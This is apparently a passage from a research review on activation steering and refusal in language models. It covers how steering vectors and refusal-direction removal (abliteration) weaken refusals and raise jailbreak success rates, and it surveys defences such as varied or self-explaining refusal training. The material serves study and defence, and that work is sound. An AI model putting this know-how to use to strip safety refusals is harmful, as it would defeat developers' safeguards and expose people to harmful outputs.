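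The sizes of the shifts support the same conclusion. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries and a random vector is 50 units long. The vector's component along *r* is typically about 50/√4096, or 0.8. If harmful and harmless prompts are 20 units apart along *r*, a shift of 0.8 closes only 4% of the gap, and half of all random vectors would widen it instead.

Each explanation could be right for some vectors. Li and colleagues computed theirs from contrasting answers, which can easily differ in compliance as well as in the intended trait. Random vectors have no such connection to refusal.

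Reversing a vector helps to distinguish the explanations, because if only *v*·*r* matters, −*v* should have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Two of the same researchers found an exception in a later study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). For one type of jailbreak, adding the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate by 16.2 points and subtracting them lowered it by 11.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, adding them raised the rate by 14.3 points and subtracting them raised it by 12.7. These are averages over three behaviours, so individual vectors could still have opposite effects when added and subtracted. If not, something other than the sign of the overlap must be weakening Llama's refusals.

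One possible cause is that many models rescale activations before each layer. If an activation has length 4 and experimenters add an orthogonal vector of length 3, the result has length 5. Scaling it back to length 4 shrinks all the original components, including the refusal component, to 80% of their size. Subtracting the vector has the same effect. Rescaling can't be the full explanation, because it would make every orthogonal vector of the same length weaken refusals equally, whereas some random vectors work on many prompts and others on few or none. How later layers process each vector must also matter.

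A more direct test would split each vector into its component along *r* and the orthogonal remainder, then add each part separately on the same prompts. If overlap with *r* explains the effect, the component along *r* should reproduce it and the remainder should leave refusals unchanged. But later layers might turn the remainder into a signal along *r*. To check this, one could add the remainder while holding the activations' component along *r* at its unsteered value in every later layer. If refusals still changed, neither the vector's overlap with *r* nor a signal along *r* created by later layers could explain the change.

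### Removing the overlap

Adding only the remainder is also the remedy that the overlap explanation suggests. Before steering, one replaces *v* with

*v* − (*v*·*r*)*r*.

If the refusal direction is *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and the steering vector is *v* = (1, −2), their inner product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The corrected vector is therefore (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which is orthogonal to *r*. Adding the original *v* to an activation of (2, 1) gives (3, −1) and lowers its refusal component from 2 to 1. Adding the corrected vector gives (3.6, −0.2) and leaves the component at 2. Unlike directional ablation, this correction changes only the steering vector.

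Li and colleagues found that this correction usually reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change under one template fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. They suggest that *r* is only one of several directions that control refusal, and that later layers may recreate the component the correction removed.

This result is compatible with the strong correlation, as a simple example shows. Suppose a vector's effect on refusals is the sum of its components along *r* and a second, orthogonal direction *u*, and the component along *u* is always four times the one along *r*. Overlap with *r* then predicts the effect perfectly, but removing the component along *r* eliminates only a fifth of the effect. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the measured component causes most of the change.

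Li and Kasneci tried to find a better direction to remove. They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful prompts and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Without refusal direction | Without learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
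| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the usual refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B but only 13% and 15% in the other two models. Removing a learned direction brought the rate below its unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to that level in Llama.

Gradient descent finds the learned direction. At each step, the program removes the current direction from the steering vector, restores the vector's length, and measures how likely the steered model is to begin its replies to harmful prompts with refusal words. It then adjusts the direction to make those words more likely, under two constraints. The model's answers to prompts about the intended behaviour must stay close to those it gave with the original vector, and refusals of harmless prompts must not rise. If the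 search violates a constraint, the program gives that constraint more weight.

In a test on Llama's corrigibility vector, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points and largely destroyed the intended behaviour. With both constraints, the corrected vectors kept about 88% of the original behavioural effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly increased it in the other two models. On harmless prompts written to look suspicious, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level, but in Llama they were up to 4.2 points higher than with the original steering vector.

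Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost comes from a separable part of the steering vector. The method's success is good evidence that the cost is avoidable, but it doesn't prove that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part, because removing one component can create another. For example, *v* = (1, 0) has no overlap with a refusal direction of (0, 1), but removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) from *v* leaves (0.64, 0.48), which pushes towards refusal. The learned correction may work partly by adding such a push, which would explain why attacks on the Qwen models succeeded less often than without steering.

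The correction also has to be learned separately for each vector, which took 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end GPU. Directions learned for different behaviours in the same model had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84, so they were related but not interchangeable. Removing the average of the three directions from a new sycophancy vector reduced the increase in Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for that vector instead brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

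### Changes in other behaviours

Steering can accidentally change refusal and other behaviours, a side effect that *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) calls entanglement. The benchmark, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, applies five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It steers refusal, hallucination or bias and measures the effects on 18 datasets. It calculates entanglement as the square root of the average squared change in score on the datasets outside the area being steered. If four scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(25/4), or 2.5 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts accidental improvements as entanglement.

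Removing refusals worsened social behaviour most consistently. For example, the models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. Effects on moral judgment and explicit bias were severe in Llama-3.1-8B but negligible in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily become more toxic or less moral. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 points in every case, so reasoning tests alone would have missed most of the side effects.

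Steering aimed at another problem could also weaken refusals. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the information in its prompt, the model became partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgments. This happened even when they applied the vector only to prompts that met a similarity condition. The same kind of steering moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma-2-2B's to the left.

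Siu and colleagues normally reject any steering setting that changes predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Removing this filter made steering more effective for refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing the filter with a similarity condition kept most of the added effectiveness with less entanglement. The condition worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set it. The researchers suggest that entanglement comes from superposition, the overlap between stored features, but they did not test this.

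### Passing ordinary checks and failing under attack

Goyal and Daumé argue that a steering method should meet three standards of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it also keeps closely related behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce refusals of harmless ones. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the prompts change, for example when someone adds a jailbreak. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

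In their experiments on false refusals, described earlier, every method made the models easier to jailbreak, which shows why the third standard matters. The results were similar when the data used to compute the vectors contained no examples of correct refusals.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen 7B's activations. In a plot of the first two principal components, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests may therefore do the same for disguised harmful ones. Two components leave out most of the activation, so the plot can't show whether another direction would still separate jailbroken requests from harmless ones.

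The intended effect of steering can also weaken when prompts change. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions to choose each method's steering strength, then kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. A vector meant to reduce hallucination raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt assigned the model a role. In Qwen2.5-7B, assigning a role made almost no difference, although steering had raised that model's score by only 0.06.

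One response is to include jailbreaks when fitting or adjusting a vector. Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks, but Li and Kasneci provide some evidence that it can. They trained their corrections on three fixed jailbreak templates and also tested them on three attack methods not used in training. Across all attacks and steering strengths, the corrected vectors never raised the average success rate by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered level. The tests did not include prompts designed to defeat the correction, which would be a harder test.

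## What predicts whether a shift will work

Within a single model, steering can work well for one behaviour and fail for another, or work on most prompts and backfire on the rest. Researchers have linked these differences to the examples used to build the vector, the layer, the steering strength, the curvature of the model's response and the model's existing abilities. They have tested the first four on refusals, but the main evidence on how agreement between examples affects steering, and most of the evidence on existing abilities, comes from other behaviours.

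### Agreement between examples

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each behaviour had its own set of questions with two possible answers. For example, a question about preferring immediate rewards offered a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The researchers recorded the activations with each answer filled in and subtracted one set from the other. The steering vector was the average difference over 250 questions.

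They then tested each vector on 500 new questions, measuring the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer. If steering raises this gap from 1 to 3, the effect is 2. If steering lowers it from 1 to 0.5, the sample has moved the wrong way, even though the target answer still scores higher.

All seven kinds of training prompt tested produced vectors that worked on average, but 29–43% of samples moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. A vector with no consistent effect would move about half the samples the wrong way, so steering essentially failed for the worst behaviours.

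Directional agreement helps predict which behaviours these are. It is the average cosine similarity between each example's difference and the mean difference. The table shows two toy sets of three differences.

| Differences | Average | Cosine similarities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.87 |
| (12, 5), (12, −5), (−12, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.92, 0.92, −1.00 | 0.28 |

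Both sets give the same steering vector, (4, 0). But in the second set, adding that vector moves the third example in exactly the wrong direction, which you couldn't tell from the average alone.

Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer samples moving the wrong way. Researchers can compute agreement before they steer anything, so it is a useful warning sign. But increasing it doesn't necessarily improve a vector. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors worked no better than the others. This is probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so every difference included their effect on the activations, whether or not it was relevant to the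 behaviour. Agreement is therefore most informative for comparing behaviours with the same kind of prompt.

Braun and colleagues tested only one model, at one layer, on multiple-choice questions. None of the 36 behaviours was refusing harmful requests.

### Separation along the vector

The second predictor is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project both groups onto the vector and compute the discriminability index,

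*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the groups' averages and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4. For Gaussian groups, a threshold at 0 would then classify 98% of activations correctly. If the standard deviations are 2, *d*′ is only 1 and the threshold classifies 69% correctly.

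Behaviours with a higher *d*′ were easier to steer. This isn't fully independent evidence, since *d*′ and directional agreement were themselves correlated.

The thesis also measured separation along the directions of two linear classifiers. These directions could separate the two groups completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. That result means little, because the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

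Refusal should do well by this measure, because simple classifiers distinguish new malicious requests from safe ones with high accuracy in the middle and later layers of many models. This may be one reason researchers can steer refusal more reliably than many of the 36 behaviours.

### The choice of layer

Xu and colleagues tested how the choice of layer affects refusals by shifting LLaMA-2-7B's activations at a single layer (0, 10, 20 or 30). The attack success rate rose at every layer except layer 0, the only one of the four where their classifier couldn't tell malicious requests from safe ones. They suggest that once a layer represents safety in a linearly readable form, later layers use that information to produce the response.

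The result fits this explanation, but layer 0 has a simpler explanation. A classifier that can't separate the two kinds of request gives a nearly arbitrary direction, so a shift along it would probably fail whatever the later layers do. Xu and colleagues also measured success by phrase matching, so garbled text may account for part of the increase at the other layers.

Directional agreement can also help find a good layer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, 2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences at every layer, using activations from the end of the prompt. Layers with high similarity were more likely to allow strong steering, and the best layers varied from concept to concept. Across three model families, an automatic search limited to the 15 layers with the highest similarity needed an average of 39.8% fewer trials to get within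 5% of the best result.

Some researchers argue that steering often appears to fail because the experimenters didn't find the right layer. This is a fair objection to studies that use the same layer for every behaviour, including the study of 36 behaviours. A behaviour that looks impossible to steer at layer 13 may respond well at layer 18.

Some differences between concepts remain even after search. Robertson and colleagues also measured how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) for questions about money and (0, 1) for questions about health. The average points along (1, 1) and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. For concepts whose directions changed more, the search took longer and its best result was worse. The correlation between the amount of change and the best result was −0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth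 of the variation in best results between concepts.

### Why strength has a lower and an upper limit

A toy example shows why a small shift may do nothing and a large one may ruin the text. Suppose that, for each unit of steering strength α, a vector meant to cause refusals raises the score of "Sorry" by 1 and the score of "never" by 1.5, but leaves the score of "Sure" unchanged. The model writes the token with the highest score.

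| α | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "never" | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | "Sure" |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | "Sure" |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | "Sorry" |
| 10 | 4 | 11 | 13 | "never" |

Below a strength of 3, steering changes the scores but not the answer. Between 3 and 6, the model begins a refusal. Above 6, it writes "never", and if the vector dominates the scores at every position, it keeps repeating the word.

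For some prompts, no shift strength produces a refusal. If "Sure" starts with a score of 8, "Sorry" needs a strength above 7 to overtake it. But "never" overtakes "Sure" at about 6.7, so the model goes straight from its normal answer to broken text.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction and also finds an upper limit on useful steering strength. At large strengths, the probability can concentrate on a few tokens, and the output can become independent of the prompt. The paper recommends finding the strength at which this breakdown begins and searching only below it.

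In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering Qwen3-4B towards refusal raised its refusal rate on unsafe requests to a peak of 90–95%, but at higher strengths the rate fell almost to zero. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern with a lower peak, between 40% and 77% depending on the dataset. According to the paper, refusals fell because strong steering disrupted the models' reasoning. The fall doesn't show that the models had started to help with unsafe requests.

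The best strength also depends on how much it matters if the model refuses harmless requests. Qwen3-4B also refused more of these as strength increased, up to about 52% on one test set. Joad and colleagues found that the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests was largest at intermediate strengths and closed at higher ones. Choosing the strength only to maximise refusals of harmful requests may therefore produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

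Vectors also differ in how strongly they must be applied to raise the refusal rate. Khan and colleagues measure steerability as the lowest tested strength that raises the rate by 10 percentage points. They chose 10 points because rewording the prompts alone changed the rate by 3 to 4 points.

Outside refusals, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that the steering strength that derails an answer varies widely between sparse-autoencoder features. Individual answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average quality score of 50 could mean that half the answers are good and half are useless.

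In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) argue that a fixed steering strength can't suit prompts with different meanings. For each prompt, their method samples several candidate strengths from a range that depends on how closely the prompt's concept vector matches the steering vector, then chooses one by comparing their effects on the answer scores. This improved the scores on more than 77% of prompts. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as coordination between AI systems, so the result may not apply to refusals.

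The upper limit still applies to newer models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested steering for honesty and compassion on Qwen3.6-27B. It found that when a vector was added at a fixed strength, higher strengths moved activations farther from their original positions and produced less coherent text. Two methods that controlled the size of each shift moved the activations much less.

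For refusals, computing the strength from the activation seems to help. Xu and colleagues compared their formula with a single hand-picked strength applied to a fixed range of layers. The formula raised the share of useful answers by 2 to 10 points and reduced language flaws by up to 20 points. But it determined both the layers and the strength, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

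### How many examples a vector needs

The number of examples required depends on how well they agree. Suppose each example's difference is the true vector plus independent noise at right angles to it, and has a cosine similarity of *c* with the true vector. Averaging makes the noise smaller, so the average of *n* differences has a cosine similarity with the true vector of about

1 / √(1 + (1 − *c*²) / (*c*²*n*)).

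Five examples give a similarity of about 0.95 when *c* is 0.8, but only 0.42 when *c* is 0.2. When *c* is 0.2, even 150 examples give 0.93.

In Braun's thesis, for most of the 36 behaviours, 150 pairs gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one computed from 500 pairs. Behaviours that were easier to steer generally needed fewer pairs.

Refusal seems to need very few examples. Xu and colleagues found that SCAV needed only five malicious and five safe requests to reach an average success rate close to 100% on LLaMA-2-7B, as measured by phrase matching, while the two earlier methods did much worse with the same data. This is compatible with the larger numbers of examples in Braun's thesis because a vector doesn't have to match the ideal direction closely to move an activation across a boundary. A less accurate vector can still move it across with a longer shift, but that is more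 likely to damage the text.

### Where the examples come from

*Genesis Steering* tests whether a model's own fine-tuning examples make better refusal vectors than other data. It uses Tülu-3-8B, whose training data are public, and computes vectors from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers in each of seven safety datasets, three of which were part of Tülu's training. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength changes a coherent response from refusal to compliance or the reverse, averaged over the two kinds of change. This makes it higher than the success rate at a single strength.

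The results give little evidence that using the model's own training data helps. On Tülu, the average score was 95.7% for the three datasets it was trained on and 89.1% for the other four. But the gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B (91.1% and 82.1%), which, as far as anyone knows, was not trained on any of the seven. Within one of the training datasets, examples that Tülu's developers had left out also worked as well as those they had used (92.8% and 92.4%). One unusually poor outside dataset caused much of the gap on Tülu, and without it the difference would be only about 1 point.

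The three training datasets therefore seem to contain good examples for both models, whether or not the model was trained on them. A developer choosing data for a refusal vector would learn more by comparing several datasets than by checking which ones were in the model's training data.

For cases where the real training data are unknown, the same study ranked examples by estimates of whether the model had seen them before, then computed vectors from the highest-ranked ones. On Tülu, these vectors scored 97.4–97.9%, compared with 96.6% for random selections. On Llama, one ranking lowered the score from 94.3% to 48.9%, and 41% of prompts produced garbled text at some steering strength. The paper suggests that the selected refusal and compliance examples were closer together in activation space. If so, this is some evidence that separation between the groups matters for refusals too.

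Another approach is to clean the activations before computing a vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each activation from only the latents that differ most between the two groups. They tested six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts each, and measured how much steering increased the share of responses that showed the intended behaviour.

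Cleaning raised the effect of the difference-in-means vector for AI coordination from 38 to 46 points. For refusal, it lowered the effect of the difference-in-means vector from 34 to 32 points and raised that of a classifier's vector from 32 to 34, each a difference of one prompt out of 50. The comparison also favors cleaning, because the cleaned figures are the best of four settings and there is only one figure for each original vector. These results give little sign that this kind of noise limits refusal vectors.

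### Curvature

A small part of a vector can have a large effect if the model is very sensitive to it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use curvature to look for such parts. Their loss is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen token, such as "Great" for positive text. The slope of the loss is how fast it changes as the steering vector changes, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes.

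Curvature can differ by direction, as in a long valley that curves sharply across its width and only slightly along its length. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvectors include the directions of greatest and least curvature. Azizi and colleagues call these the sharp and flat directions.

Suppose the second derivative is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the steering vector is (0.2, 1). The curvature along the vector is (100 × 0.2² + 1 × 1²) / 1.04, or about 4.8. The first entry accounts for 80% of that curvature but only about 4% of the vector's squared length (0.04 of 1.04). Setting that entry to zero gives (0, 1), which has a curvature of 1 and still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original vector.

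Azizi and colleagues did the same with real vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They computed each vector from 20 pairs of examples, estimated the sharp directions from 12 other prompts, and subtracted the vector's components along the 15 sharpest. These components usually made up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. The corrected vectors did better than the originals in all 25 tests on longer text, which covered sentiment, honesty and refusal. In one layer of Mistral, for example, the score for positive text rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

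In the refusal tests, the goal of steering was to make models refuse more harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering, 36–44% with the original vectors, and 88–98% with the corrected ones. Llama refused 62% without steering, 24–52% with the original vectors, and 74–76% with the corrected ones. In the four tests where the original vectors pushed the wrong way, reversing them wasn't enough, because the corrected vectors still produced refusal rates 23 to 38 percentage points higher than the reversed ones.

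These are large improvements, but the original vectors were unusually poor. In other studies, adding a difference-in-means vector reliably caused refusals. The vectors here had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.20 with refusal directions computed by the method of Arditi and colleagues, so they may have represented something other than refusal. The correction may help much less when the original vector is good. The refusal measurements were also imperfect. The unsteered Mistral model's refusal rate was 12% by the main method, which relied mostly on phrase matching, but 52% according to a judge model.

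The explanation is less certain than the improvement. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify sharp directions erratically, with effects that vary from prompt to prompt. Steering along the sharp component alone moved 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. Erratic effects should move about half of inputs the wrong way, so they don't easily explain the cases near 100%. Random vectors also moved 60–86% of inputs the wrong way in most conditions. Almost any disturbance may therefore make the target token less likely, and sharp directions may simply disturb the model more.

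### What the model can already do

Steering can only make a model use abilities it already has, according to informal experiments from 2024 that applied the SCAV method to languages. Llama-3-8B could already answer in English and French, and shifts switched it from either language to the other. The switch to French was less complete. Some answers began in English, and one added English translations in brackets after the French phrases.

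The same method failed for Arabic. The model produced a few Arabic characters, but the text was incomplete or meaningless. The classifiers had separated the two kinds of prompt accurately, so the model could distinguish requests for Arabic even though it could not write the language well. It also did poorly when prompted directly for Arabic, which supports the idea that the shift failed because the model lacked the ability.

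A follow-up makes this conclusion less certain. The experimenter repeated the test on a version of the model fine-tuned for Arabic. This version could answer in Arabic when asked, although the text became repetitive. Steering could switch it from Arabic to English, but steering it from English to Arabic still produced repeated fragments. The model's Arabic may still have been too weak, or the vector may have been poor. The experimenter also reported only a few examples, with no success rates.

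Steering never made the programming model Codestral-Mamba refuse coherently, which suggests that a similar limit applies to refusals. A model that has hardly learned to refuse may need further training before a vector can make it refuse more.

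## Why some models resist

The same kind of edit can stop nearly all of one model's refusals and only a few of another's. Some causes have little to do with how a model learned to refuse. Later layers can undo a shift, system prompts restore more refusals in some model families than in others, and steering can't give a model an ability it lacks. Researchers have also traced resistance to the wording of the refusals in the training data, the reasoning some models write before they answer, and a tendency to abandon a poor answer and start again.

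### Refusals that begin with the same word

A single direction controls refusals of requests about weapons, fraud and private data, even though these requests have little in common. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the training examples, in which refusals tend to start with the same few words.

The argument starts with the activation from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. After the last layer, each word's score is essentially the inner product of that activation with the word's own vector. Training on a refusal that begins with "I" raises the probability of "I". The change to the activation that would do this fastest points along

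(the vector for "I") − (the average of all word vectors, weighted by their current probabilities).

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "I", (0, 1) for "Sorry" and (−1, −1) for "Sure", and the model is certain to begin with "Sure". A refusal that begins with "I" pushes the activation along (2, 1), and one that begins with "Sorry" pushes it along (1, 2). If every refusal in the data begins with "I", every push is along (2, 1), whatever the request was about.

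Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors is effectively spread over. It is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, divided by the largest sum of squared projections that any single direction can give. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, starting with the largest, the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Identical pushes have a stable rank of 1, because one direction accounts for all of their squared length. For the pushes (2, 1) and (1, 2), the squared lengths add up to 10. The best single direction lies halfway between them and accounts for 9 of that total, so the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11.

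The stable rank of the refusals' first words is one divided by the most common word's share. If we represent each first word by a vector with a 1 in that word's entry and 0 everywhere else, the squared lengths for *N* refusals add up to *N*. Different words are orthogonal, so the most that any direction can account for is *c*, the number of refusals that begin with the most common word. The stable rank is therefore *N*/*c*. Eighty refusals that all begin with "I" give a stable rank of 1, and 80 split evenly over 16 openings give 80/5, or 16. If half of the 80 begin with "I" and the other half all begin differently, the stable rank is only 2, so a few unusual refusals in a repetitive dataset would hardly raise it.

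Variety in the words carries over only partly to the activations. In the toy example, with one refusal for each opening, the words have a stable rank of 2 but the pushes have a stable rank of only 1.11, because both pushes also move away from "Sure". Training changes a model's activations only indirectly, through its weights, so one has to measure how the activations move.

Labunets did this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each harmful request, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first word of a refusal, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights. At a middle layer, the average change pointed partly along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved activations the opposite way. The stable rank was about 1 to 3 for both the changes and the differences between the harmful activations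 and the average harmless one, although 60 requests could have given a value as high as 60.

This agreement is suggestive but incomplete. The main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a third of that direction's squared length. The steps also started from a finished model that already refused, so they don't reproduce the training that created the direction.

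### From the base model to the final one

The Allen Institute also released OLMo-2 1B at several stages of training, so Labunets could look for when the direction appears. The base model refused almost none of 60 harmful requests, and removing its difference in means had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by imitation, the model refused nearly all of them, and it still did after preference training and reinforcement learning. Removing the direction suppressed refusals at all three of these later stages, but much less after supervised fine-tuning than after the other two.

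Stable rank can't easily explain that difference. The refusal directions at the four later checkpoints were very similar, and their stable ranks largely overlapped, yet one checkpoint resisted the edit better than the others. The stages also differ in data, objectives and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the refusals easier to remove.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence because it varied only the refusals. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words in nearly equal shares. With 16 first words, at least one has to occur three times in the 40 refusals, so the stable rank of the first words is 40/3, or 13.3. Labunets trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset. The copies learned to refuse at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each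 refused at least 60% of the questions.

At these matched checkpoints, copies trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and they generally lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed a single direction. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 0.55 (22 of 40 questions) for the copy trained on 8 openings and 0.375 (15 of 40) for the copy trained on 16. The difference looks real, but it comes from one training run of each kind, and the edit still had a substantial effect on the copy trained on 16 openings.

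The vulnerability also changed during training. It peaked soon after the model learned to refuse and then declined, so a comparison at another point could have given different results.

Stable rank has another problem as an explanation for resistance. Labunets measured it without subtracting the vectors' average, so it also depends on how large their shared part is. For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a stable rank of 1.06, while (2, 1) and (2, −1) have one of 1.25, although their spread is the same and only the shared part is smaller. A weaker common refusal signal could therefore look like a more varied one. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank doesn't measure the strength of the refusal signal.

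These experiments all used one small model and removed only a single vector. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, removing several might still suppress it, but could also damage more of the model's other abilities. Labunets calls varied openings a simple way to harden a model but doubts that they would be a complete defence.

### Refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) wrote refusals in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

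To test the result, they removed a refusal direction from each model's weights and asked the model 550 harmful questions. For each model, they chose the candidate direction that lowered refusals most while keeping at least 70% of responses coherent. The table gives percentages after this edit, and the last column also gives MMLU accuracy before it.

| Model | Original model refuses | Retrained model refuses | Retrained model coherent | Retrained model's MMLU accuracy |
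|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The edit removed most of the original models' refusals and left all of their responses coherent. It lowered the retrained models' refusal rates by at most about 9 points, and it damaged their text and, in two of them, their knowledge. This damage mainly affects the person who makes the edit, since retraining alone lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.3 points.

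Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one place and that longer ones spread it out. Their measurements are consistent with this. The edit reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the retrained version.

Labunets's account would also predict the result, because the first word of an answer that opens with an overview depends on the topic. A third possibility is that the overview postpones the refusal. If the computation that produces the refusal happens only after a paragraph of neutral text, a direction taken from the end of the request may miss much of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the opening, length and content all changed together. Its main comparison is also with the original models. Comparing the new models with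 versions fine-tuned on the same requests with short refusals would show how much of the improvement came from extra safety training alone.

Researchers are still proposing new defences. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) notes that most existing defences require training, and instead edits the weights of a finished model. *INSEP* (2026) aims to make the refusal direction inseparable from the rest of what the model needs. It also tabulates how earlier defences were tested in their original papers, including some measures that only one paper used. The choice of tests matters because a defence that stops one edit may not stop another. In Young's tests, for example, Gemma-4-31B withstood the plain edit but not the corrected one.

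### How the training objective changes steering

Developers also choose how to train a model to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models in three ways (by imitation, on written reasoning and on preferences) and compared the resulting refusal directions. In all three models, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning.

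The training methods also differed in where the refusal signal was strongest. The researchers measured the gap between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, relative to the activations' typical length. After imitation or preference training, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B peaked in a range of layers and then shrank. After training on reasoning, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the gap after preference training was largest in the late layers.

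They then used activation patching to find the parts of each model that influenced refusals most. In Llama, the most influential component they tested after imitation training was an attention head that worked against refusing. After training on reasoning, it was an MLP near the end of the model, and after preference training, several MLPs shared the influence. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence regardless of the training method. The training method and the model's design therefore both affect how a model refuses, so a finding about one model's refusals may not hold for another that behaves the same way.

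A moderate shift towards refusal reduced Llama's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5% after imitation and from 28.5% to 11.5% after preference training, but only from 31.5% to 24.5% after training on reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, so the first two models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed with any of the training methods. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method gave everything a developer would want: refusals that don't depend on a few components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. Being easy to correct conflicts with resistance, because a model that an attacker can't easily edit may be hard for its developer to edit too.

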